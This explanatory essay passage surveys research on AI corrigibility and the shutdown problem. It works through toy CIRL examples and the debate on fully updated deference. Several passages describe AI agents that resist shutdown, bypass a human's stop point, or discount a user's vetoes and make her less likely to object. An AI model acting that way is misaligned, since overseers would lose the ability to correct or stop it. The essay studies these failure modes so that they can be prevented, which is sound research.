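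A person may also have no way to express a correction. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. At one point, she can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side is a good move for the shape she wants, but both are good moves for the other shape. If the robot gives her shape a prior probability of b and assumes that she plays perfectly but isn't trying to communicate, a block on the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). This is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case, whichever move she chooses, the robot makes the remaining one and completes the wrong shape. The paper's solution is a robot that expects her to choose moves that signal which shape she wants, so it can come to interpret a block on the side as a sign that she wants her shape and not the other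 one.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a robot in the cooperative game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. The first of these rules out mistaken vetoes, so the proof doesn't cover an assistant that thinks Ana's veto was a mistake.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

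Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online reference on AI alignment, argues that uncertainty about its goal won't keep an agent deferring for long. An agent that defers because people know more about its goal can do better by avoiding being switched off, learning as much as possible from observing them, and then pursuing the goal itself. In the invented case above, a robot that could learn for free whether the action was good would expect 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 6 from deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

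Designers might try to make the agent believe that it can't learn its goal by observing people. Arbital argues that this would also remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the correct goal, and if that is so, it can learn the goal by observing them.

An agent that stopped deferring would do little harm if it had learned the right values. Arbital accepts that a learning process that reliably led to those values would solve most of the problem. Even an agent that was certain of a person's values might have reason to listen to her because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, she may know something about the world that it doesn't. Ana, for example, might have heard that her mother was ill.

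The argument is much stronger when the mistake model is wrong, because more evidence can then make the agent confident in the wrong values. The AI in the heroin model became certain in this way. An assistant that is sure Ana acts out of guilt will expect her to object when it cancels her visits, so it learns nothing when she does.

### Deference as a fixed requirement

Designers can avoid relying on the agent's uncertainty by requiring it to obey a veto whatever it believes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* applies this to the robot with the wrong sign. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action first and shutdown afterwards. If the robot works, it takes the safe action and she gets 1. If it is faulty, it takes the risky action but shuts down before doing any harm, so she gets 0. Her average payoff is now 0.9, and she no longer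 risks losing 50.

The paper recommends putting the shutdown command in a small, separate module that engineers can check thoroughly, so that the command works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot must also have no reason to disable or avoid the module. When the faulty robot was able to bypass the point at which the human could stop it, it did.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) proposes a less rigid arrangement in which an AI chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight. The AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it is uncertain about what the human values, so becoming certain wouldn't necessarily make it stop asking.

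A fixed requirement to defer leads to worse outcomes when the person is mistaken. If the robot is correctly 95% sure that an action is good, and the person judges correctly only 60% of the time, acting alone is worth 9 and deferring is worth 5.5. A rule with no exceptions would also give the toddler control of the car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore states the requirement relative to specified circumstances, since the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. Someone then has to judge whether those circumstances apply, and if Ana's assistant makes that judgment, it can again discount inconvenient choices.

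Even a veto without exceptions removes the gain from relabelling only if Ana uses it often enough. Suppose the assistant scores 0 whenever she vetoes its plan, and that she vetoes a restful evening with probability v but never vetoes a visit. The assistant's expected score is 0.95(1 − v) if it calls the visits mistakes and 0.3 if it accepts that she values them. Relabelling still scores higher unless she vetoes more than about 68% of restful evenings. She may veto far fewer if she is tired or doesn't notice the message. The assistant therefore gains from anything that makes her less likely to object. The designers could reduce this problem by treating silence as a refusal, but Ana would then have to approve every plan.
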